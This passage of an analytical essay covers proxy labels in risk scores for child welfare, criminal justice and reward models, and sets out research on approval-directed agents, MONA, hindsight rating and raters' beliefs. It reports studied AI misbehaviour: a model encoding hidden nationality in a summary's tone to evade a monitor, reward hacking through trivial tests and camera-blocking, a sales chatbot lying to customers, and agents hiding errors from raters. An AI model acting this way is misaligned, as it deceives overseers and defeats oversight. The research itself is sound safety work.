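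A mismatch between the target and what the decision-maker cares about is only one of the seven problems. A model with a perfect target might still predict poorly, because much of what happens to people is unpredictable. It might also fail in a new place. In some jurisdictions that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build the tool. People may also be unable to contest a decision, or an accurate prediction may lead to a harmful decision. The argument does not apply easily to reward models, which judge answers rather than people's futures.

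### The reply from the unaided decision

Defenders again compare the model with the same institution's unaided decisions. In a news report carried by the Pulitzer Center, Dalton, by then director of the county's Department of Human Services, objected to asking workers to make such decisions "with incredibly imperfect information".

There is good evidence that screeners' unaided decisions differed by race. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019 in which the screener could choose whether to investigate. Before the tool was introduced, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a White child. Afterward, the gap shrank by 3.3 points. The overall gap partly widened again in later years, although the reduction among high-risk referrals lasted. This result compares decisions to investigate,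 so it does not depend on treating removal as harm. It is harder to establish whether the new decisions were better for children, because the paper measures that using removals and investigators' findings.

The reply does little to answer critics who want another target. It compares a removal score with no score, but they want it compared with a score trained on something closer to harm. It also supports part of their case, because any institutional habits that are a problem for the screeners are also a problem for the labels. A model can smooth out differences between individual workers, and racial gaps did vary less among the county's screeners once they had the tool. But a model cannot remove a habit that most of the institution shares. The reply works here only if no better target is available, and that depends on the data, not on how badly people decide without a score.

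The argument is more effective against critics who reject individual prediction. A screener choosing which families to investigate will predict something even without a score, and so will a judge deciding whom to release. Removing the score leaves those predictions in place and makes them harder to examine. The Allegheny results are also the kind of justification that Wang and colleagues ask developers to provide, at least on racial gaps.

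However, the reply assumes that the decision itself stays the same. Eubanks would prefer "universal floors under everyone" to a system for deciding who deserves help. A county that offered support to every referred family would have less need to rank them. A wrong prediction would also do less damage if it led to an offer of childcare instead of an investigation. A comparison with unaided screeners also does not show a family how to challenge its score, and many families in Allegheny may not know they have one.

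## The view that the overseer's approval is the right target

Defenders and critics of child welfare scores agree that a child's removal from home is a proxy for something else. But sometimes the reaction is itself the outcome that matters, as when a company wants its chatbot to write poems that a certain reader enjoys. The reader can't be wrong about enjoying a poem the way a court can be wrong about whether a child is in danger.

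### When a reaction makes the outcome so

An overseer's reaction *constitutes* an outcome if the reaction itself makes the outcome true. It is only *evidence* of the outcome if the outcome would be the same whatever the overseer did. For example, a child's arm can be broken even if no caseworker hears of it, and a statement can be false even if every rater likes it. In the notation used earlier, when the reaction constitutes the outcome, *s* = 100% and *f* = 0 by definition, so q(x) = p(x) and a model that predicts the reaction also predicts the outcome.

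This applies less often than it seems to. When a court records a failure to appear, usually by issuing a warrant, the record itself gives the defendant that legal status. But it is only evidence that the defendant was absent, since clerks make mistakes, and weaker evidence that the defendant was running away, since people also miss hearings because they are ill or never received the notice. Predicting the record is enough for a court planning how many warrants it will have to process, but not for a judge who wants to know whether a defendant will flee.

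Even with the poem, raters' approval is only evidence of what the user will like. Each reader decides whether they like the poem, but a reward model learns from raters, who are usually people other than the user.

A child's removal is both an outcome in its own right and evidence of danger at home. A court order places the child legally in care, so a county deciding how many foster homes to recruit should predict removals exactly as courts order them, mistakes included. The order also reflects a judge's finding that the home was dangerous, and that finding can be false. Allegheny County uses its predictions to help call screeners decide whether to send an investigator. Screeners are mainly concerned with the danger, so for their purpose removal is mostly evidence of it.

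Approval is a reasonable target when someone asks a chatbot for a bedtime story, because that person wants a story they like. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together wants the truth, and their approval is only evidence that the answer is true. Some AI safety researchers argue that an AI system should aim at its overseer's approval even in cases like this, because a system that pursues outcomes directly is more dangerous.

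### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed such a system in 2014. In *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital, he imagines an AI agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. For each action he could take, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not have to rate every action, because Arthur predicts what Hugh would say after, for example, a few hours' thought.

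Suppose Arthur has made a mistake and can either report it or conceal it. On reflection, Hugh would rate reporting it at 0.8 and concealing it at 0.2. But concealing it would protect Hugh's good opinion of Arthur, so Arthur's later actions would receive ratings totalling 5 instead of 4. An agent that maximises the sum of all its ratings would conceal the mistake, because concealing it yields 5.2 and reporting it yields 4.8. Arthur compares only the ratings of the two actions themselves, 0.8 and 0.2, so he reports it. He may know that concealment would raise his later ratings, but this could affect his choice only if Hugh, on reflection, approved of Arthur managing his opinions, which is unlikely.

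The argument relies on a hypothetical Hugh who understands what he is rating. Developers can't collect ratings from him, so in practice they would train Arthur on the real Hugh's ratings. Arthur would then gain by making each action look good to the real Hugh. In a later essay on Arbital, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano accepts that training could favour actions such that "merely viewing them will distort the human's judgment". He adds that some researchers consider this a fatal flaw.

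The method also makes Arthur less capable. He acts only on ideas that look good to both him and Hugh, so the less able of the two limits the quality of his decisions. At chess, he would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when they aren't. Christiano hopes to recover much of the loss by giving the hypothetical Hugh more time, more computing power and assistants. Hugh could also judge smaller decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should examine next, and many such decisions might together produce a better player than Hugh.

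But an overseer does not need to know everything. Christiano imagines an AI system choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. If the system's evidence favours box A by 70% to 30%, an overseer with the same evidence and as much time to think will approve of choosing A, the box more likely to hold the diamond. Approval is only evidence of where the diamond is, but aiming at it loses nothing as long as the overseer has all the information the system has. Much of the case for approval depends on that condition.

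The ratings must also reflect how much is at stake. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives −100 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and 0.9 for needless caution, the expected rating for driving falls to about −0.01, and Arthur does not cross. Picking the better of two answers has the same limitation as rating actions only 1 or 0, because a single choice does not record how much better the answer was.

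### MONA, a way to train on approval

RLHF for single answers already resembles Christiano's proposal, since each answer earns its own score. The proposal matters more for an agent that takes many steps, because the agent can use an early step to improve its later scores. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned the proposal into a training method for such agents, called *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

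Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action *a* at step *i* that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + the expected value of [γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …],

where *s* is the situation, *r* is the reward and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA drops the expected later rewards and puts the overseer's approval, A, in their place:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + A(sᵢ, aᵢ).

The approval A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways whose value the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while MONA limits that incentive to the current step. The agent can still gain by making the current action look better than it is.

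One of their tests used invented loan applications. A language model summarised each application, and a second model monitored the summary and penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The first model then accepted or rejected the application after seeing only its own summary. The researchers had built the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, and this decision matched the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

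The ordinarily trained model scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. When the researchers switched the nationality on each application but kept the correct answer the same, the ordinary model's score collapsed, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

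Both models had the same rewards, so the experiment is good evidence that ignoring later rewards removes the incentive to pass hidden information to later steps. It is much weaker evidence about approval, because the only approval signal for the summary was the monitor's penalty, which barely affected the result. In one run the team accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the ordinary model still hid the nationality in the summary's tone.

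A programming task came closer to testing whether the method produces better work. The model earned a reward for writing correct tests for a program, and then another for writing a program that passed them. When the task was to sort a list, the ordinary model wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on tests the researchers had kept back.

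How well MONA works can depend on the quality of the approval. In a third task, on a small grid, the agent should push one box into a hole, but it can get more reward by first blocking the camera that watches the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from the original team's released data, that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training. Under MONA it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. But that approval was calculated using prior knowledge of the ideal behaviour. Heath replaced it with estimates from two small models trained to predict whether an action belonged to intended behaviour or to cheating. In the best run the agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

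That result is hard to interpret, because an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat. Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The runs do show that we can't assume results obtained with a perfect overseer will hold for a reward model, which only predicts the overseer's reaction.

Farquhar and colleagues expected MONA to sacrifice some performance even with ideal training. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, because developers could still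 mostly detect and correct cheating by those systems.

### Approval with hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, start from the opposite worry, that an overseer who judges too early knows too little. They argue that whether advice is helpful depends on what happens when someone follows it. A user who rates a conversation as it ends has to predict those consequences, and the conversation may have distorted the prediction. Training on such ratings rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic.

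Their remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, delays the rating. After a customer talks to a shopping chatbot and decides what to buy, another AI model simulates the result, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed. The rater then judges the conversation knowing this result. The simulation does not depend on how the chatbot described the product, so exaggeration no longer raises the rating.

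In the training experiments, a large language model played both customer and rater. Each customer had a requirement and a choice of three products, whose features only the chatbot could see. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,250 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 scored 0.8.

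| Training feedback | Average rating at the end of training (−1 to 1) | Average value to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| With simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings had learned to lie. In one example, it told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The simulation did not have to be very accurate. When the researchers used the small chatbot model itself to simulate the results, the average value was still positive, at 0.12.

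Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in the two ways. Right after the conversation, people rated them almost the same, giving an average of 3.74 out of 5 to the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 to the one trained with hindsight. Once buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the averages were 2.65 and 3.71. Buyers chose to return the product 64% of the time with the first chatbot and 23% with the second.

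A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer either chatbot. But the same customers approved at one moment and disapproved a few minutes later, so anyone who thinks approval is the target in itself has to say which approval counts. The natural answer is the better-informed one, but choosing it already relies on the facts about the television. The study is also a favourable case for hindsight, because one checkable fact settled whether the advice was good and the participants learned it within minutes. Medical or career advice may take years to judge.

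### Judging before or after

Imagine an AI agent that maintains a shop's payment system, in which some payments fail. A routine repair would fix some of the failures. An unusual repair would fix nearly all of them, but the overseer can't see why it would work. The agent could also switch off the error log, which would let the failures get worse without anyone noticing. The figures below are invented:

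| Plan | True value | Overseer's rating beforehand | Overseer's rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine repair | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unusual repair | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Switch off the log | −4 | 0 | 9 |

An agent trained on ratings given beforehand chooses the routine repair, which is 3 points worse than the best plan. An agent trained on ratings given afterwards switches off the log, because an empty log looks like success, and this is 12 points worse than the best plan. If the second agent has no access to the log, it chooses the unusual repair.

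Suppose the agent can switch off the log in a share *t* of such jobs and always does so. Rating afterwards is then worth 8(1 − t) − 4t = 8 − 12t on average, compared with 5 for rating beforehand, so it is better only if *t* is below 25%. If switching off the log did ten times as much damage, with a true value of −40, *t* would have to be below about 6%. The case for rating beforehand gets stronger as agents gain more ways to interfere with the evidence and as the possible damage grows.

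Simulating the consequences avoids the problem only if the simulation shows the overseer the consequences that matter. If it shows whether payments go through, the overseer will rate switching off the log badly, but if it shows only the log, that plan will still get the highest rating. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem in their loan task. They let a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The summaries again conveyed nationality through tone, because this swayed the copy towards the "correct" decision.

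I don't think this contradicts the shopping results. A chatbot can't change whether a television has 8K resolution, but the agent in the loan task could influence the result that determined its approval. The two methods also address different failures. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA can't stop a chatbot from flattering a user, since flattery takes only one step, and they would rather solve this by improving the overseer's judgement than by revealing outcomes. Hindsight seems the better choice for a chatbot giving one piece of advice with a checkable result, but I would rather have the overseer judge beforehand when an agent can alter records over many steps.

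Child removals and arrests are also judgements made after the fact, but hidden evidence is less of a risk there because no algorithm trains parents or defendants to hide it.

### Overseers who approve of what they do not understand

Judging beforehand protects the shop only if the overseer understands what switching off the log means. If the agent calls it "routine log maintenance", the overseer might rate it 6, and the agent would then choose it over both repairs. Language models can learn to mislead their raters, so this is a serious objection to using any form of approval as the target.

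A commenter on *MONA*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, asked whether the agent would just learn actions that look good to its judges and accomplish nothing. One reply was that for an AI system of modest ability, most errors would be small and easy to recover from. An overseer might mistakenly approve of clicking on a restaurant's menu instead of its booking link, but would then approve of going back. The reply also suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each click, which would add a little hindsight. This is reassuring about agents of modest ability, but not about an agent that understands its overseer better than the overseer understands it.

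For more capable agents, the usual answer is to inform the overseer better. Christiano would make the overseer more powerful along with the agent, using each trusted AI system to help oversee the next. Farquhar and colleagues suggest asking the agent to explain itself, or commissioning a research team or a prediction market, in which traders bet on what will happen. They also warn that delegating is risky. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was so promising, because the market would forecast the reward without revealing what the traders had noticed.

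Christiano treats it as an open question whether any overseer can be informed well enough. He suggests that real training could allow perhaps a week of discussion between people and existing AI systems, far less than the long reflection he would ideally want. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah warn that a harmful plan might look best to people at every step, or that an agent might pursue goals of its own that it picked up in training, even though MONA gives it no incentive to.

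The reply also weakens the original claim, because better information can improve an overseer's approval only if something other than approval determines what counts as an improvement. If the overseer is judging whether two medicines are safe together, the standard is whether they are in fact safe together. Approval may still be the safer training target, because an agent that needs its overseer's agreement at each step has fewer ways to do damage. But this is a reason to use approval as a means to good outcomes, and the overseer's knowledge is still what most needs checking.

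## The view that the reaction is a flawed measurement to be corrected

In the earlier example, the police arrested 6% of group A and 8% of group B, although more people offended in A. Someone who knew that the police catch 20% of offenders in A and 40% in B could recover the true offending rates by dividing 6% by 20%, which gives 30% for A, and 8% by 40%, which gives 20% for B. Many statisticians think of removals, arrests and ratings this way. They agree with the critics that the institution's habits shape the data, but they would keep the data, estimate the effect of those habits and remove it.

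In the notation used earlier, the correction is

p(x) = (q(x) − f(x)) / (s(x) − f(x)).

The training data supply only q, the chance of a reaction. The values of s and f must come from elsewhere, and a wrong value can undo the correction. Someone who believed that the police catch 25% of B's offenders would estimate B's offending rate at 32% and again rank the groups in the wrong order.

### Five sources of error

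Misjudged outcomes are only one reason why a label can mislead. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, trace the others with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A person's records, together with things that only the decision-maker knows, influence a decision. The decision can then influence both the outcome that matters and the label that stands in for it. They identify five sources of error:

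- **Outcome measurement error:** label bias under another name.
- **Intervention effects:** the decision changed the outcome.
- **Selective labels:** labels are missing because of an earlier decision.
- **Selection bias:** past decisions depended on people's characteristics, so the data contain too many of some kinds of case and too few of others.
- **Confounding:** something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome.

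| Source of error | Child welfare | Criminal justice | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | Courts remove poor children more readily at the same level of danger | Police make more drug arrests in some areas than in others with equal drug use | Raters prefer confident answers, even false ones |
| Intervention effects | An investigation brings help, and the danger passes | Supervision before trial prevents a crime | A filter corrects an answer before the rater sees it |
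| Selective labels | The agency screens out a referral, so no removal follows | A judge detains a defendant, who then has no chance to reoffend outside | Raters never see most of the answers a model could give |
| Selection bias | Investigated families have longer records than other families | Released defendants have shorter records than detained ones | Developers collect ratings mostly on easy questions |
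| Confounding | A caller's alarm prompts an investigation and is also a sign of danger | A defendant's family support encourages release and also prevents crime | An engineer sends suspicious answers to raters without recording why |

Guerdan and colleagues apply only measurement error to ratings, because a rater's verdict doesn't change the answer. The other four entries in that column are analogies in which the decision is how the developer handles answers before they are rated.

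Different errors need different remedies. Suppose an agency finds a family in serious trouble and arranges help, and no removal follows. A model trained on such cases learns to rate similar families as low risk, even though they are safe only with help. Guerdan and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of training underestimates risk most for high-risk people who would benefit most from help. To correct this, the developer has to estimate what would have happened without the help, rather than how often courts misjudge danger.

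They therefore divide the work into two steps. In the measurement step, a developer estimates the outcome from the label and any other records. In the prediction step, a model learns to predict that estimate. Data held back from training can test the prediction step but not the measurement step, because nobody has the true outcomes to compare with the estimates. A developer who trains directly on removals still takes a measurement step, by assuming that removal and harm are the same.

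A thought experiment called the Oracle Test can expose such an assumption. The developer imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what concerns remain. An agency that could perfectly predict which children would be removed from their homes would still not know which children were in danger. Researchers often overlook this problem. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with a model's help, and 66 of them treated the label as the outcome itself.

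### How many hidden offences would change the finding

Nobody knows how many people reoffend without being caught. Fogliato and colleagues use *sensitivity analysis*, which calculates how large an unknown error would have to be to overturn a result. They apply it to the finding that COMPAS is *calibrated* by race, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score have the same rate of rearrest.

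They define α as the share of White defendants who reoffended without being arrested. They assume that there are no false arrests and, for simplicity, that the police catch every Black defendant who reoffends, so α represents the extra hidden offending among White defendants. For each value of α, they count that share of White defendants as reoffenders, consider every way of spreading them across the scores, and repeat the calibration test. They then look for the smallest α that changes the result.

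When α is 4%, COMPAS may fail the test, depending on which defendants are the hidden reoffenders. At about 7%, it fails whichever defendants they are. Another test compares the races at each score from 1 to 10. Twenty hidden reoffenders are enough for COMPAS to fail this test if they all scored 8. If at most a tenth of the White reoffenders at any score are hidden, 30 are needed. Such a failure would mean that White defendants reoffend more often than Black defendants with the same score.

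The method can also overturn a finding of bias. Fogliato and colleagues built a score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it overestimated White offenders' risk of rearrest. If just 6.9% of White reoffenders had escaped arrest, the score could have been calibrated for reoffending.

Hidden offences also make it hard to know how well a score ranks people. COMPAS gives a White defendant who is later rearrested a higher score than one who is not about 69% of the time. If 5% of White defendants are hidden reoffenders, the figure for reoffending could be between 63% and 76%. If 12% are, which would make the two races' reoffending rates equal, it could be between 51% (barely better than chance) and 84%.

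α measures a difference between the races. The police solve so few crimes that a hidden share of 7% is plausible, but low arrest rates overall don't reveal that difference. There is good reason to expect a difference for drug crimes, as the marijuana arrests that Mayson describes suggest. For violent crimes the evidence is disputed, and the difference might be in the opposite direction. The analysis shows that the finding of calibration is fragile but doesn't show that it is false, and it doesn't change the scores that a court receives.

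### Replacing spending with illness

Sometimes the records already contain a better label. US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used one that predicted each patient's future health costs. Spending is a reaction to illness, but it also depends on whether the patient can get care.

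Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the algorithm rated Black patients' needs as lower. Removing this disparity would raise the share of extra help going to Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The remedy is to train the model on a more direct measure of need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues note that Obermeyer and colleagues found this made the predictions more accurate and fairer. However, the evidence comes from one algorithm at one medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out.

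This correction was possible because the records showed both what the health system had spent on each patient and how ill the patient was. But people who rarely see a doctor have fewer tests and diagnoses, so their recorded illness may still understate their needs. A child welfare agency can use hospital records of injuries in the same way, but serious injuries are rare. Chatbot developers often have an easier task, since they can check code and facts directly.

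Guerdan and colleagues suggest testing a new label by training a model on it and checking the model against several other plausible labels. The check is useful when the labels have different flaws. If a model trained on rearrests also predicts reconvictions, the result is only weak evidence that it predicts crime, because a conviction normally requires an arrest first.

### What the rater could see

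Raters often see only part of an AI system's work, such as a short log of the many commands an agent ran. Standard RLHF treats the rater's preference as a judgement of what the agent did, but the rater can judge only what they believe it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proposes including that belief in the model of the rater. The value a rater gives a log is then the average value of everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each possibility is.

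In one example, an agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a mathematics library. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message in the log. Installing only Python is worth 1, and installing both is worth 6. Suppose a rater sees only the Python message and thinks there is a 10% chance that NumPy was installed too. The rater then values this log at 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

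The agent can also print a detailed report of the installation. The rater would rather not read it, so the true value falls to 5, but 5 looks much better than 1.5. Standard RLHF therefore trains the agent to print the report. A developer who knows the rater's belief can do better. Ratings of other logs reveal that installing only Python is worth 1, so the developer can solve

0.1v + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5

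and recover v = 6, the true value of a quiet success.

Things can go wrong when the agent can hide a failure. In another example, the agent has installed a graphics driver and can then install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. It can also suppress error messages.

| What happened | True value | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped after the driver | 1 | Driver installed |
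| CUDA installed | 11 | Driver and CUDA installed |
| CUDA failed, error visible | −4 | Driver installed, then an error |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | Driver installed |

A rater who sees only the driver message might think the agent is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure. The rater then values the log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 for an honest failure. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, attempting it openly is worth 3.5 on average. Attempting it with errors hidden is worth only 3, but the rater values it at 4.5 on average, so standard RLHF trains the agent to hide errors. To prevent this, the rater would have to be more than 83% sure that such a log concealed a failure.

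In this example, even a developer who knows the rater's belief learns only that stopping and hiding a failure have an average value of −2. Stopping could be worth 1 and hiding −5, or stopping could be worth −5 and hiding 1, in which case the agent should hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call what remains unknown the *ambiguity*. They point out another case in the same example, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors.

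Ratings of another kind of log could resolve the ambiguity. Suppose that a gap in the timestamps makes the rater 80% sure of a hidden failure, and the ratings imply that this log is worth −3.8. Only the values 1 and −5 fit both logs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proves more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs about different observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

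The developer still has to know those beliefs. A developer who thought the rater was only 60% sure about the log with the gap would arrive at 7 and −11 instead of 1 and −5. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors about beliefs lead to small errors about values, but the size of those errors depends on the case. The 2025 paper, which is purely theoretical, also considers less exact belief models, which need only be flexible enough to represent whatever the true beliefs would allow.

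Lang and colleagues tested their correction in four simulated cases. Standard RLHF missed the best behaviour in all four. The corrected version found it in three, although the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. The raters were also simulated, so the researchers knew exactly what the raters believed. With real raters, a developer would have to ask them what they thought had happened, or show some of them the complete record and compare the ratings.

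### Why reactions alone can't supply the correction

All of these corrections use something besides the reactions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this is unavoidable when inferring what a person wants. They model a person as a reward function, R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, p, which turns those wants into actions, including mistaken ones. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R).

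They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is short, because one possible planner produces the same behaviour whatever the person wants. Even someone who knew what a person would do in every situation could not rule out any reward function from that alone.

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help in inferring what people want from what they do. Two explanations are simpler than a realistic one, which has to specify each human bias and how strong it is. The first is that people never make mistakes, so whatever they do is what they want. The second is that they want nothing and just behave as they do. A third explanation, that people want the opposite of what we think and are consistently bad at getting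 it, is about as simple as the realistic one.

In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand, but her opponent, Bob, is playing as though his is even stronger. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and trust the odds, or she may believe Bob has the better hand and want to flatter him by letting him win. Her friends could probably tell which, but only by relying on what they assume about people. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs *normative assumptions*, and they think a few might be enough to infer the rest from data.

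The bonus for agreement described earlier presents the same difficulty, because comparisons can't show whether a rater enjoys flattery or mistakes it for accuracy. To find out by asking the rater, the developer would have to assume that people understand their own reasons and report them honestly.

The theorem matters less for child welfare and crime, where the outcome does not depend on what the overseer wants. Someone outside the agency can examine the child, but nobody has a separate record of what a rater truly wants.

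### Which assumptions are plausible

It is reasonable to assume that most very serious injuries to children reach a hospital, and that doctors treat them whether or not the child welfare agency has a file on the family. Hospital data are therefore a good outside check, but only for physical harm, since neglect may leave no medical record. It is much less plausible that agencies notice danger equally often in every kind of family, or that courts never remove a child unnecessarily, so a developer who corrects removal data should try a range of values for both error rates.

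The assumption that nobody innocent is arrested is safer for serious crimes, where the police have less discretion, than for minor ones. Victim surveys can help estimate how many robberies and assaults the police miss, and sometimes whether they miss more by one group than another. Drug offences have no victim to survey, so researchers have to rely on people's own reports. Researchers can't tell from either source which of two defendants with the same record reoffended without being caught, so a correction for a whole group is easier to defend than a corrected score for one person.

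Developers of reward models know exactly what each rater saw, whereas a county doesn't know exactly what a judge noticed. They can also run experiments, such as giving some raters the full log. The assumption that raters choose well given what they believe is harder to justify. Lang and colleagues call their version of it optimistic, since real people make other mistakes. When an answer can be checked, developers can measure those mistakes. If raters prefer a more courteous answer to an equally accurate blunt one, the developer has to decide whether courtesy is part of a good answer or a bias to remove.

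## When predicting the reaction better means predicting the outcome worse

Developers usually judge a score by how well it predicts reactions in cases they held back from training. Many also give the model all the data they have, expecting useful information to improve its predictions and the rest to have no effect. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that when the label is biased, extra information can make a model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

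Their result bears on whether a model that predicts the reaction better also predicts the underlying outcome better, a question that divides the four views. People who defend using removal or arrest as a label rely on the answer being yes, at least most of the time. AI safety researchers have raised a similar doubt about models that learn from people's answers.

### Two people with the same arrest record

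Suppose police arrested two people twice each last year. The first lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where 40% of offences lead to an arrest, and the second lives in a neighbourhood where only 20% do. Two arrests suggest about five offences by the first person and ten by the second, so the first has probably offended less.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues make this comparison without numbers, and the figures here are invented. Suppose also that the neighbourhood does not affect behaviour, that the average offender commits six offences a year in both places, and that each person's offending moves halfway back to that average the following year.

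| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Likely offences last year | 5 | 10 |
| Expected offences next year | 5.5 | 8 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.2 | 1.6 |

A model that uses only the arrest records predicts 1.9 arrests for both people. A model that also uses their neighbourhoods predicts 2.2 for the first person and 1.6 for the second, which is exactly right about arrests. But the second person is the more dangerous one, so anyone who reads these predictions as a guide to crime will rank the two people in the wrong order, whereas the simpler model ranks them equally.

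### Why an extra feature can do harm

Let Y be the underlying outcome, Y′ the recorded reaction, X the features a model already has, and Z the extra feature. The simple model predicts the average reaction given X, and the complex model predicts it given X and Z. Let D be the adjustment for Z, which is the complex prediction minus the simple one. In the example, D is +0.3 for the first person and −0.3 for the second.

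Among cases with the same X, the simple prediction is the average of the complex ones, so the adjustments cancel out. Squaring each model's errors, averaging them and subtracting then leaves very little. If E stands for an average over all cases, adding Z changes the mean squared error by

−E[D²] when the target is the reaction, and

E[D²] − 2E[DY] when the target is the outcome.

The first quantity is never positive, so extra information can't worsen an ideal model's predictions of the reaction. The second is positive whenever the adjustment is uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the outcome among cases with the same X. In the example, E[D²] is 0.09 and E[DY] is −0.375, so adding the neighbourhood reduces the squared error for arrests by 0.09 and increases it for offences by 0.84.

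Zanger-Tishler and colleagues draw a practical rule from this for a single feature with a linear effect. A developer should leave the feature out if, with the other features held fixed, it correlates with the reaction and the outcome in opposite directions. The rule misses some harmful features. Since E[DY′] equals E[D²], a feature helps only if the adjustment's covariance with the outcome is more than half its covariance with the reaction, so a feature that correlates with both in the same direction still does harm if its correlation with the outcome is too weak.

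This effect comes from errors that the features can predict, not from random errors. If the reaction equals the outcome plus noise that is independent of the features, a model trained on reactions makes the same adjustment as one trained on true outcomes, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show in their supplement. The extra feature then improves both predictions equally. The formula gives a similar result when *s* and *f*, the chances of a justified and an unwarranted reaction, are the same for everyone and *s* is larger than *f*.

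### Simulated crimes and recorded illnesses

To see how large the effect can be, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated people with a neighbourhood, a pattern of behaviour and an arrest record over two periods. They set three coefficients to 0.4: the effect of policing on arrests, the effect of behaviour on arrests, and the link between a person's earlier and later behaviour. They varied only β, the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour. The complex model, which used neighbourhood as well as earlier arrests, always predicted later arrests better.

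Among people with equal earlier arrests, when β is 0, the neighbourhood has a covariance of about 0.31 with later arrests and −0.064 with later behaviour, so the simple model predicts behaviour better. According to their formulas, the covariance with behaviour turns positive at a β of about 0.09, but the simple model still predicts behaviour better until β reaches about 0.38. At that point the neighbourhood affects behaviour almost as much as it directly affects arrests.

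Their next test used 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The data included real rearrests but not who had reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending. They made the chance of reoffending depend on age, earlier arrests and an adjustable effect, ρ, for arrests in heavily policed districts. A 30-year-old with two earlier arrests has a 43% chance of reoffending if arrested outside such a district. If arrested inside one, the chance is 21% when ρ is −1 and 67% when ρ is 1. The model without location ranked people by risk of reoffending more accurately when ρ was negative, while the model with location did better when ρ was sufficiently positive.

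This test doesn't reveal the true value of ρ. The two-person example gives a reason to expect it to be negative. But police forces also send officers where they expect more crime, and if they are right, the location of an arrest contains information about offending. Arrest data alone can't determine ρ, so a developer who includes or excludes location is relying on an assumption about crime.
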